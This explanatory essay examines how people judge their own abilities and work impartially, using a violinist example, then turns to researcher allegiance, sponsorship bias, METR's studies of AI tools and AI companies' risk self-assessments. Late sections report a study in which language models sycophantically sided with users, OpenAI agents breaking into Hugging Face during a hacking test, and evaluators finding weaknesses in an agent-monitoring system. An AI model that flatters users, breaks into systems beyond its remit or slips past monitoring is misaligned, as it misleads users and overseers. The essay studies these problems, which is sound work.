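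She may be able to keep her wish from influencing that standard by basing it on other people's playing. She has less to gain or lose when she compares two strangers, so she comes closer to meeting Rawls's condition. Standards are also closer to the subjects philosophers designed the method for, since what makes a performance good is partly a matter of values. But she may foresee which standard would favor her, and she still has to find out how well she meets it. Agreement among her own judgments can't establish that, just as it can't establish facts about fruit flies.

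Beisbart and Brun leave it to separate theories of perception, memory and testimony to determine which judgments are credible. The violinist would therefore need to find out how often panels are right and how far she can trust her memory of a concert. She can use the answers in seeking reflective equilibrium, but she can't get them just by making her beliefs fit together.

Other people's opinions won't necessarily converge with hers either. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model of a community in which every member uses the method and reaches an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. The violinist and her teacher could likewise each have a perfectly coherent view of her playing and still disagree about whether she can win. To find out who is right,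 they need evidence that doesn't depend on what either of them already thinks, such as a count of the late entries on a recording.

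## Which methods of impartial inquiry work on one's own case?

Impartial inquiry applies the same standards whichever conclusion the inquirer would prefer. A violinist who counts her late entries while hoping to find few may fall short of this by deciding that the doubtful ones were on time. The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith described a similar ideal for morality in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought that we judge our own conduct by trying to see it as an impartial spectator would, and that we often do this badly. Before we act, our eagerness keeps us from judging fairly, and afterwards we avoid looking at anything that would make us think less of ourselves. His remedy was to rely on general rules, which we form by watching how other people behave.

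The American philosopher C. S. Peirce applied a similar idea to inquiry in general. He used the term "sham reasoning" for cases where the conclusion determines the reasoning instead of the other way round. Susan Haack, who developed the idea in the 1990s, describes a sham reasoner as someone who argues for a claim that no evidence would persuade her to give up. A genuine inquirer wants the true answer, whatever it is. The violinist who would have blamed the acoustics if her comment sheets had been discouraging was a sham reasoner, even though her argument was good.

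Sham reasoners usually think they are inquiring, so telling the violinist to be a genuine inquirer won't help her much. She needs a method that changes something her wish would otherwise influence, such as what comes to mind, what information she has or who makes the judgment.

### Looking inward

The easiest method is to look for bias in one's own thinking and resolve to be fair. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. A second class compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85). The students did not think they were less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking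 or underestimating how long a task will take. People tend to notice these faults eventually, but they may not notice a biased judgment because it can feel just like a fair one.

In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and said how objective measures would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 thought they had rated themselves too favorably, while 63% thought they had been accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. But some of them may have been better than average, and Pronin and colleagues had no independent measure of their qualities.

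Their last study avoided this problem by assigning success at random. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenters gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid. Students in these pairs rated how much the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test at 4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their own opinion at 3.57. The gap was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when the experimenters asked about a "self-protective" tendency.

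Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to the weight people give introspection, even though bias tends to work outside awareness. If nine in ten biased people and nine in ten unbiased people find no bias when they look inward, finding none is no evidence of fairness. The violinist therefore learns little from searching her thoughts for signs of wishful thinking.

### Considering the opposite

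She may do better with a specific task. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two ways of reducing bias. In one experiment, people assessed new evidence on a social issue, and in the other, people tested an impression of someone's personality. People in studies like the first tend to find evidence for their own side more convincing, as Edwards (1996) describes among supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

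The experimenters told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They prompted others to consider the opposite possibility, either by instruction or through materials that made it more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. The instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted, so a wish to please them is unlikely to explain the difference.

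Considering the opposite brings other facts to mind, whereas being told to be fair gives people a goal but no method. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar effect with anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. Anchoring occurs even when people don't want a particular answer, so the method may help with one-sided thinking in general.

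People didn't judge their own talents in any of these experiments, but the violinist can easily adapt the method. Before she reads her next comment sheet, she can list reasons why a good panel might rank her low. If she wants to blame a low ranking on the dry hall, she can ask whether she would have mentioned the hall after a high one. She only has to imagine a different result, which is easier than imagining that she wanted to lose. But because she chooses the reasons herself, she may list only those she can easily dismiss, and her teacher could probably give her better ones.

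### Base rates and scored predictions

Outside information, such as a base rate, can include facts that the violinist would not have thought of. A base rate is how often something happens among similar people. If 40 players usually compete for a seat, a typical player has a 2.5% chance of winning it. Among players who came second in their last three auditions, one in five may have won the next one. Among graduates of her music school, the figure might be one in eight.

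These figures differ so much that she could choose whichever one she likes. She should therefore decide which group she belongs to before she looks up the results. A narrow group resembles her more closely, but may contain so few players that its figure is unreliable.

The violinist also has to use the base rate, not merely know it. In Pronin and colleagues' second survey, students admitted to underestimating how long tasks take at least as readily as they said it of their classmates. Pronin and colleagues doubt, from their own experience with late manuscripts, that admitting this stops people from doing it again. The violinist should start with the base rate and adjust it for what is special about her, instead of starting with her hopes and lowering them.

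She can also keep score of her predictions. A common method, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes each prediction by the square of its error. If she gives an event a probability *r*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if it happens and *r*² if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p*, her average penalty will be

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *r* equals *p*. If she says 90% when her chance is 60%, her average penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.33, so exaggerating worsens her score in the long run. This may give her little incentive to be accurate, since even large bonuses for accuracy had little effect on wishful thinking in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. The main benefit is that she will have a record of how confident she was, so she can't later misremember it.

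Two or three auditions a year are too few to reveal a pattern, so she should also predict smaller things, such as whether her teacher will find more than two late entries in a recording. If she makes 20 separate predictions, each with 80% confidence, and is well calibrated, about 16 should come true, and there is only a 3% chance that 12 or fewer will. If only 12 do, she is probably overconfident about such things. But a good record on late entries wouldn't prove that she is realistic about winning, which matters to her much more.

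Cusimano and Lombrozo review some related research in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*. People who think it important to consider evidence against their beliefs tend to make more accurate predictions about both basketball games and world events. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that adopting the attitude, or keeping score, would make someone more accurate.

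### What other people judge better

Other people don't share the violinist's view of herself, but they lack some of her information. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposes that people should judge themselves best on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety. Others should be more accurate about very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people have more at stake when they judge these in themselves.

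Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes a study in which 165 people rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them too. Researchers then compared the ratings with how people behaved and performed in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, for example, an unfriendly experimenter had them give a speech about what they liked and disliked about their own bodies. Observers then watched videos of the speeches for nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

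People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and the two were about equally accurate about assertiveness and talkativeness. The violinist should therefore trust her own judgment over her friends' about how nervous she was at an audition. She has more at stake in whether she played well, and others can hear her playing, so their opinions should count for more on that question.

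Asking friends is compatible with the earlier advice not to rely on their praise, because friends can be too kind and still put people in the right order. In Vazire's research, friends and family rated people higher than people rated themselves, but those they rated highest tended to score highest on objective measures. Vazire writes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that people's own ratings of qualities such as intelligence and beauty had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. So the violinist should ask a friend to rank her among several players rather than ask how good she is. If the friend gives every player between 8 and 10 out of 10, an 8 puts her at the bottom of the friend's range.

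Later research suggests that others don't always know more about a person's talents. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, compared self-ratings and peer ratings with test results for 233 people aged 14 and 215 aged 18. Both kinds of rating were valid guides to numerical ability and creativity, although Vazire had found that friends were better judges of creativity. Among the 14-year-olds, only the peer ratings were a valid guide to verbal ability. According to a summary of this and related studies in *Believing in one's abilities*, people mostly knew more than others about their own skill at understanding themselves and dealing with other people. None of these studies tested musical performance.

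The violinist may also hear other people's opinions without changing her own. Vazire reports that small amounts of feedback had little effect on how people saw themselves. The violinist should decide how much weight to give her judges' opinions before she hears them.

### Fixing the criteria and hiding the results

A wish has less influence on a judgment if the person decides beforehand how to make that judgment. Before recording ten practice auditions, the violinist could write down that she will count herself ready if at least eight contain no more than two late entries. She would also need to define a late entry and say what would justify discarding a recording. This is close to Smith's advice to rely on general rules. The experiment in which Dunning and his colleagues supplied definitions of vague traits somewhat supports this advice.

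Without a fixed criterion, she could try one measure after another until she passed, just as she could keep asking colleagues until one cleared her. A fixed criterion prevents this, but her wish may still have led her to set it too low. She could ask her teacher to set it, or test it first on recordings of players whose audition results she knows.

Blind analysis goes further by hiding the result while researchers decide how to analyze their data. In a 2015 *Nature* article, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other fields to adopt the practice from particle physics and cosmology. A computer might swap the labels on two groups or add a secret number to every measurement. The researchers check for errors and settle their methods before seeing the real results. MacCoun and Perlmutter noted that new estimates of physical constants used to fall suspiciously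 close to previously published values. Physicists had apparently looked harder for mistakes when a result surprised them. This pattern is better evidence that the bias exists than that blind analysis corrects it.

The violinist could use blind analysis to find out whether her rhythm has improved. A friend takes short excerpts from this year's and last year's recordings, shuffles them and removes the dates. The violinist discards any with poor sound, counts the late entries in the rest and then learns which year each came from. She will recognize her own playing, but the method still works as long as she can't tell the years apart.

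### How much blinding changes a judgment

Blinding can also prevent a judge from knowing whose result is whose. In a medical trial, a blinded assessor decides whether a patient has improved without knowing whether the patient received the treatment. Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones can mislead about the effect of blinding, because blinded trials may also be larger and better run. Hróbjartsson's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* considers it more reliable to compare blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients within a trial.

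Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, using 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes were subjective, such as how well a patient was functioning. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 36%, as measured by the odds ratio (the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it). Yet blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed in 78% of their assessments, and misclassifying about 3% of patients was enough to produce the exaggeration.

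A few misjudgments can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 100 patients receive a drug, 100 receive a placebo, and a blinded assessor finds that 16 in each group are still ill. The odds ratio is 1, so the drug seems to do nothing. An unblinded assessor who hopes that the drug works counts three of the sick patients on the drug as healthy and three of the healthy patients on the placebo as ill. Now 13 patients on the drug are counted as ill, and 19 on the placebo. The odds ratio is (13/87) ÷ (19/81), or about 0.64, so the drug seems to reduce the odds of still being ill by 36%. The unblinded assessor misjudged only six of the 200 patients, and might have had a plausible reason each time.

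The size of the effect is uncertain. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a range of 4% to 57% for the exaggeration in these subjective yes-or-no outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies that made comparisons within the same trials, covering 83 trials, and found an exaggeration of 14%. Some comparisons between different trials have found little or no effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible average difference in four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no average difference from unblinded assessors in 858 trials, even for subjective harms. The within-trial comparisons are still the better guide for the violinist, because they show what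 happens when someone who knows the desired answer judges the same evidence as someone who doesn't.

Blinding prevents bias from entering a judgment, whereas most other methods try to correct it later. The review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical technique can reliably remove such bias once it is there. Many orchestras have candidates play behind a screen, which helps protect them from the panel's prejudices but not from their own bias about their playing. A violinist who wants to check her opinion of her own playing needs judges who don't know how she plays. They could rank unlabelled recordings of the same piece by her and five other players.

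### Self-blinding in language models

The violinist can't listen to her own recording without knowing that it is hers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, January 2026) tests what happens when a decision-maker can judge without this kind of knowledge. The paper compares this to taking the view of Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who doesn't know which person is "me." People are bad at imagining what they would think if they didn't know something, even when they are paid to try. But a language model can send the question to a fresh copy of itself that has never seen the biasing information.

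Christian and Mazor tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 on 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about someone, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender to make 520 versions. They also removed race and gender from each scenario to get each model's blind answer. The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from their own blind answers, measured in logits (the logarithm of the odds of answering yes). A difference of 1.34 logits raises a 50% chance of a yes to 79%.

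| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario with race and gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Both the full and the redacted scenario, with an instruction to consider only the redacted one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

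The instructions reduced some of the models' favoritism towards particular groups. But all of them moved the answers further from the blind ones, and the instruction to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. When the models received the answer of a properly blinded copy, they usually adopted it. Their answers then came closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favored any group. When it was up to them to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, even when instructed to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them, and they sometimes left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

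A second experiment is closer to wishful thinking, because it concerned sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with its user. Christian and Mazor wrote up 60 disputes, each with both parties' accounts, and varied only which account the user claimed as "my side." Both models strongly favored the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other party. Giving the models access to a blind verdict reduced the bias but did not remove it, because they didn't always follow the verdict. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't.

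Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. This may go too far, since the user's identity could have kept influencing the answer as before, without anything like knowledge. Both models are also well behind the leading ones, which may respond differently. But the result suggests a precaution for people too. If the violinist can overrule her blinded judges after she hears their verdict, she may do so more often when they rank her low, so she should agree beforehand on the conditions for overruling them.

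### Is it biased to be harder on welcome conclusions?

Wishes tend to make welcome conclusions look better supported than they are, so the violinist might demand more evidence for them. One objection is that this is also a bias and would lead her to underrate herself. We can test this objection with the earlier example of colleagues who judge whether her rhythm is steady and are wrong 20% of the time.

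| Her rule | Chance of being cleared if her rhythm is unsteady | Chance of not being cleared if her rhythm is steady |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one colleague | 20% | 20% |
| Ask a second only after a bad verdict, and accept the second | 36% | 4% |
| Ask a second only after a good verdict, and accept the second | 4% | 36% |
| Ask three colleagues and accept the majority | 10% | 10% |

The objection is correct about the third rule, which merely replaces one kind of error with the other. The fourth rule makes both errors less common than asking one colleague does, because the person following it gathers more evidence and treats good and bad verdicts alike. She may still have a practical reason to require a higher probability before acting on good news, for example if that would mean giving up a secure job.

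People who try to correct for a bias can also overshoot. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) showed people words for certain traits, then asked them for a judgment in a seemingly unrelated task. The words normally drew people's judgments towards those traits, but people who had been reminded of the earlier task shifted the other way. This result is only suggestive, because researchers have had trouble reproducing many findings of this kind. GPT-4.1 also overshot when Christian and Mazor told it not to be sycophantic. If the violinist knew how much her wish inflated her judgments, she could correct for it. Since she doesn't, she is better off with a method that limits the wish's influence from the start.

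Inquiry can be impartial even if nobody is wholly impartial. An assessor who badly wants a drug to succeed can't favor it without knowing which patients received it. Cusimano and Lombrozo note that philosophers widely accept that values should influence which questions scientists study and how much effort they put into answering them. Many object only when values influence what scientists conclude. By this standard, the violinist can investigate her chances because she longs to win and still be impartial, as long as she would accept either answer.

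The objection applies more strongly to everything that happens before a test. The violinist's hopes may influence whether she asks judges at all, which ones she approaches, and which recordings she sends them. She may not even think she ought to be impartial. In one study that Cusimano and Lombrozo describe, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. They considered him more justified in believing the chance was zero. No method will help someone who thinks this way about her own future, because she will see no reason to use it.

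### Preparing for the next audition

Suppose the violinist has to decide about the teaching job before the audition. She writes down that she will decline the job only if she has at least a 40% chance of winning. Her first estimate is 60%. She looks for signs of bias and finds none, but she knows this is little evidence that she is unbiased. When she lists reasons why she might lose, she remembers how strong the other candidates are and lowers her estimate to 50%.

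She then compares herself with players who came second in their last three auditions, and finds that 20% of them won the next one. In her record of small predictions, things she was 80% sure of happened only 60% of the time, which is another reason to distrust her first estimate. She starts again from 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She can't use her second-place rankings as evidence to raise this estimate, because she already used them to choose the group.

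Next, her teacher sends three experienced judges unlabelled recordings by her and five other players. Before anyone hears them, she and her teacher agree on what the result will mean. They estimate that 60% of players who go on to win, and 30% of those who don't, would get first place from at least two of the judges. If she does, her odds of winning will double, raising her chance to 33%. If she doesn't, her chance will fall to 12.5%.

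Two of the judges put her first. She also knows, as the judges don't, that she has been less nervous this year. She thinks this should multiply her odds by 1.2, which raises her chance from 33% to 37.5%, so she should take the job. If she had used 1.4 instead, her chance would have been 41% and she would have turned the job down. Nobody else can tell her which figure is right, so she should write hers down before she hears from the judges, when she doesn't yet know how large it would have to be to justify turning down the job.

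## What happens when researchers evaluate their own systems, including AI?

The violinist can send unlabelled recordings to judges who have never heard her play. People who develop a therapy, a drug or a computer program could arrange similar tests, but they often run the first tests themselves, and sometimes those are the only ones. They know their work better than an outsider could, and most have spent years hoping it will succeed.

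### Therapists who compare therapies

Psychotherapy researchers call a researcher's preference for one treatment over another "researcher allegiance." Someone who favors cognitive behavioral therapy and compares it with psychodynamic therapy is likely to find that cognitive behavioral therapy works better. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) reviewed meta-analyses of this effect, which are studies that pool results from many trials. It covered 30 of them and found a moderate link between researchers' preferences and their results, according to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research*.

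By the usual convention in psychology, a moderate correlation is about 0.3, which would mean that preferences account for about 9% of the variation in results. Older claims were much larger. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a figure of 69% from a 1999 study by Lester Luborsky and colleagues.

A link of either size could arise innocently if researchers prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works better, since their own trials should then favor it too. In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this explanation. If it were right, preferences and results should have been unconnected in the comparisons they examined, but they found a substantial connection. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes another meta-analysis, which covered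 79 comparisons of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress. Preferences were more strongly linked to results in studies with weaker methods. It is hard to see why weaker methods would strengthen the link if researchers merely preferred the better treatment.

A researcher can get the result she hopes for even if every patient is assessed accurately. Suppose she has well-trained enthusiasts deliver her favorite therapy, and has people who have hardly practiced the rival therapy deliver that one. The rival will then work worse in her trial, and a blinded assessor who measures the patients' recovery accurately will confirm it. Blinding protects against bias in the measurement, but this bias enters earlier, when she chooses who delivers each therapy.

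A researcher's wish for her preferred therapy to win may weaken the rival therapy in her trial, but she might also train the rival's therapists badly because she never properly understood it, which would be an honest mistake. The remedy is the same in either case. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* recommends trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side. It treats allegiance as a human tendency to believe in one's own ideas and advises against reading it as a deliberate attempt to skew results.

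Selective publication can also bias results. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists unpublished negative findings among the possible causes of the effect, along with poor training and the investigator's enthusiasm. Suppose supporters of a therapy run 40 trials against an equally good rival, and by chance each therapy comes out ahead in 20. If the supporters publish all 20 wins but only 10 of the losses, two thirds of the published trials will favor their therapy, even though every trial was accurate. A reader who sees only the 30 published trials can't tell whether the supporters held back the other ten because the results disappointed them or because journals weren't interested.

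People who study bias have preferences too. The blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) reports that Munder and colleagues found that meta-analysts who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find evidence of it. These meta-analysts may have looked more skillfully, or they may have shown the bias they were studying. If it was bias, the average effect across the 30 meta-analyses is somewhat too high.

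### Sponsors and auditors

Money can influence research in similar ways. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) examined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without the manufacturer's sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. If half of all independent studies had favorable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

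Sponsored studies did not have weaker methods by the usual measures, and more of them had satisfactory blinding, so biased assessment of patients is unlikely to be the main cause of their more favorable results. A company may instead compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. It may also mainly fund trials of drugs it has good reason to expect to work, which would involve no bias. But Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often. This mismatch is harder to excuse, because researchers normally write their conclusions after seeing the results.

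Researchers usually choose their side, so the therapy and drug studies can't fully separate their loyalty from their reasons for it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, avoided this problem by assigning people their roles. Participants estimated the value of a company, some as auditors for a would-be buyer and others as auditors for the seller. Their estimates favoured the side they worked for, even when they gave them in private and could earn money for accuracy. Moore and colleagues conclude that participants believed their own biased estimates.

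These people can't have picked their side because they already agreed with it, and they had little time to grow attached to it. So bias doesn't require years of hope, and working for someone with a stake in the answer may be enough to cause it. A duty to report honestly seems unlikely to have helped much, since they were already reporting what they believed. Unlike them, real auditors have reputations to protect, which might make them more careful, and clients to keep, which might make them less careful.

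### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In the first half of 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut their time by about 20%. The tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

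This result describes the tools of early 2025, and METR has since tried to update it. A second experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, but METR (2026) called its results unreliable. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR worried mainly about missing data. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

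Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight take 90 minutes and two take only 20, so AI cuts her total time by 24%. If she leaves out the last two because she can't face the risk of doing them by hand, the measured saving will be only 10%. She doesn't want any particular result, but her choice makes the tools she likes look less useful than they are. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

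Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be honest. A researcher can use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, but she might never have built it without AI, so the time she saved was worth little to her project.

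METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so respondents may also have been unusually enthusiastic. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed programmers down. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the survey covered different people and was about value instead of time.

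The first trial shows that people can be badly wrong about their own speed, but it is much weaker evidence of wishful thinking. The programmers may have wanted AI to help them, and one who hesitated to join the second study told METR, "I really like using AI!" But before the first trial, METR also asked outside experts for predictions. Economics experts expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. The economists weren't defending an opinion of their own programming. A widely shared expectation that AI saves time is enough to explain the programmers' first guess.

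It doesn't explain why the programmers still believed AI had saved them time after they had done the work. But each programmer did a task only once, with AI or without, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for an AI tool may also be less tiring than typing, and people may mistake less effort for less time. To test for a wish, one could show recordings of the work to programmers who have no opinion about the tool and ask them how much time it saved. If they overestimated the saving just as much, a wish would not be needed to explain the error.

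METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the survey than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but it has a stake here too, since it would reflect well on METR if its staff had learned from its own research.

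### A company's survey of its own staff

Self-assessment matters more when a company uses it to decide whether a product is dangerous. A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model can work on its own, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

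METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." The answers would have looked the same whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. A 40% chance would be alarming, while 1% would come much closer to supporting Anthropic's claim. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

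The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey had ASL-4, one of the levels in Anthropic's safety policy, in its title, and staff read in its opening lines that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could anchor people towards understating what the model could do. It considered the title and framing a minor problem and the lack of a lower option a significant one.

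Five of the 16 people first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

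Following up like this can distort a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of 16 people think the model could replace a researcher and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box.

| | People counted as saying it could |
|---|---|
| What the 16 really think | 4 |
| First answers | 3 who meant it + 3 who misread = 6 |
| After talking only to those 6 | 3 |
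| After talking to all 16 | 4 |

The three people who gave an alarming answer by mistake correct it in the conversations, but the person who gave a reassuring answer by mistake never gets one, so the final count of alarming answers is too low. This is much like the violinist asking for a second opinion only after a bad verdict. Anthropic may well have learned something true from each of the five, but it had no chance of learning whether any of the other 11 had been wrongly reassuring.

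Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) originally objected in its review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection when it updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, citing its own trial, in which programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would be too quick to say that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, and the real risk would be lower than their survey answers implied. The trial is therefore a reason to trust the survey less, but not a reason to think it understated the danger.

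Despite its objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. Like the violinist, Anthropic could be right without having shown it. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic published its report, but Anthropic did have private evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. Anthropic's belief may therefore have had better support than the case it published.

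The survey was run under conditions in which bias could easily arise, but that doesn't prove anyone was biased. Anthropic's staff may have hoped for a reassuring answer, because a finding of danwould bring extra work and restrictions. They may equally have been proud of the model and inclined to overrate it, and five of them did give higher answers at first. Anthropic could have tested whether the framing mattered by giving half the staff a neutral version, though with only 16 people it would have detected only a very large effect.

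METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement for its review, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR aims to give companies only the right to redact in future. An earlier METR (2025) review, of OpenAI's safety tests on its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, also needed the company's approval. A veto matters most when a review is favorable, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a hostile one. Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering review, so the veto gives little reason to doubt it.

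Outside review is also still optional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge and spoke of "employee-like access." Until then, companies had mostly brought in outsiders to test models shortly before release. Evaluators working inside a company could watch a model during training, see how the company makes decisions and talk to its staff.

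Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. It had already tried a smaller version that summer with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The table compares these arrangements with METR's earlier review of Anthropic.

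| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's report, spring 2026 | Private documents and answers to questions | A full review, which Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff, on site and on OpenAI's devices | A broad summary, without the right to disclose redactions |
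| Accenture at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Access comparable to an employee's, with details still undecided | No settled rules yet |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Material relevant to agreed questions, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact for confidentiality but not because a finding is unfavorable |

According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report on the summer trial, but the public did not see it. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood have not checked this.

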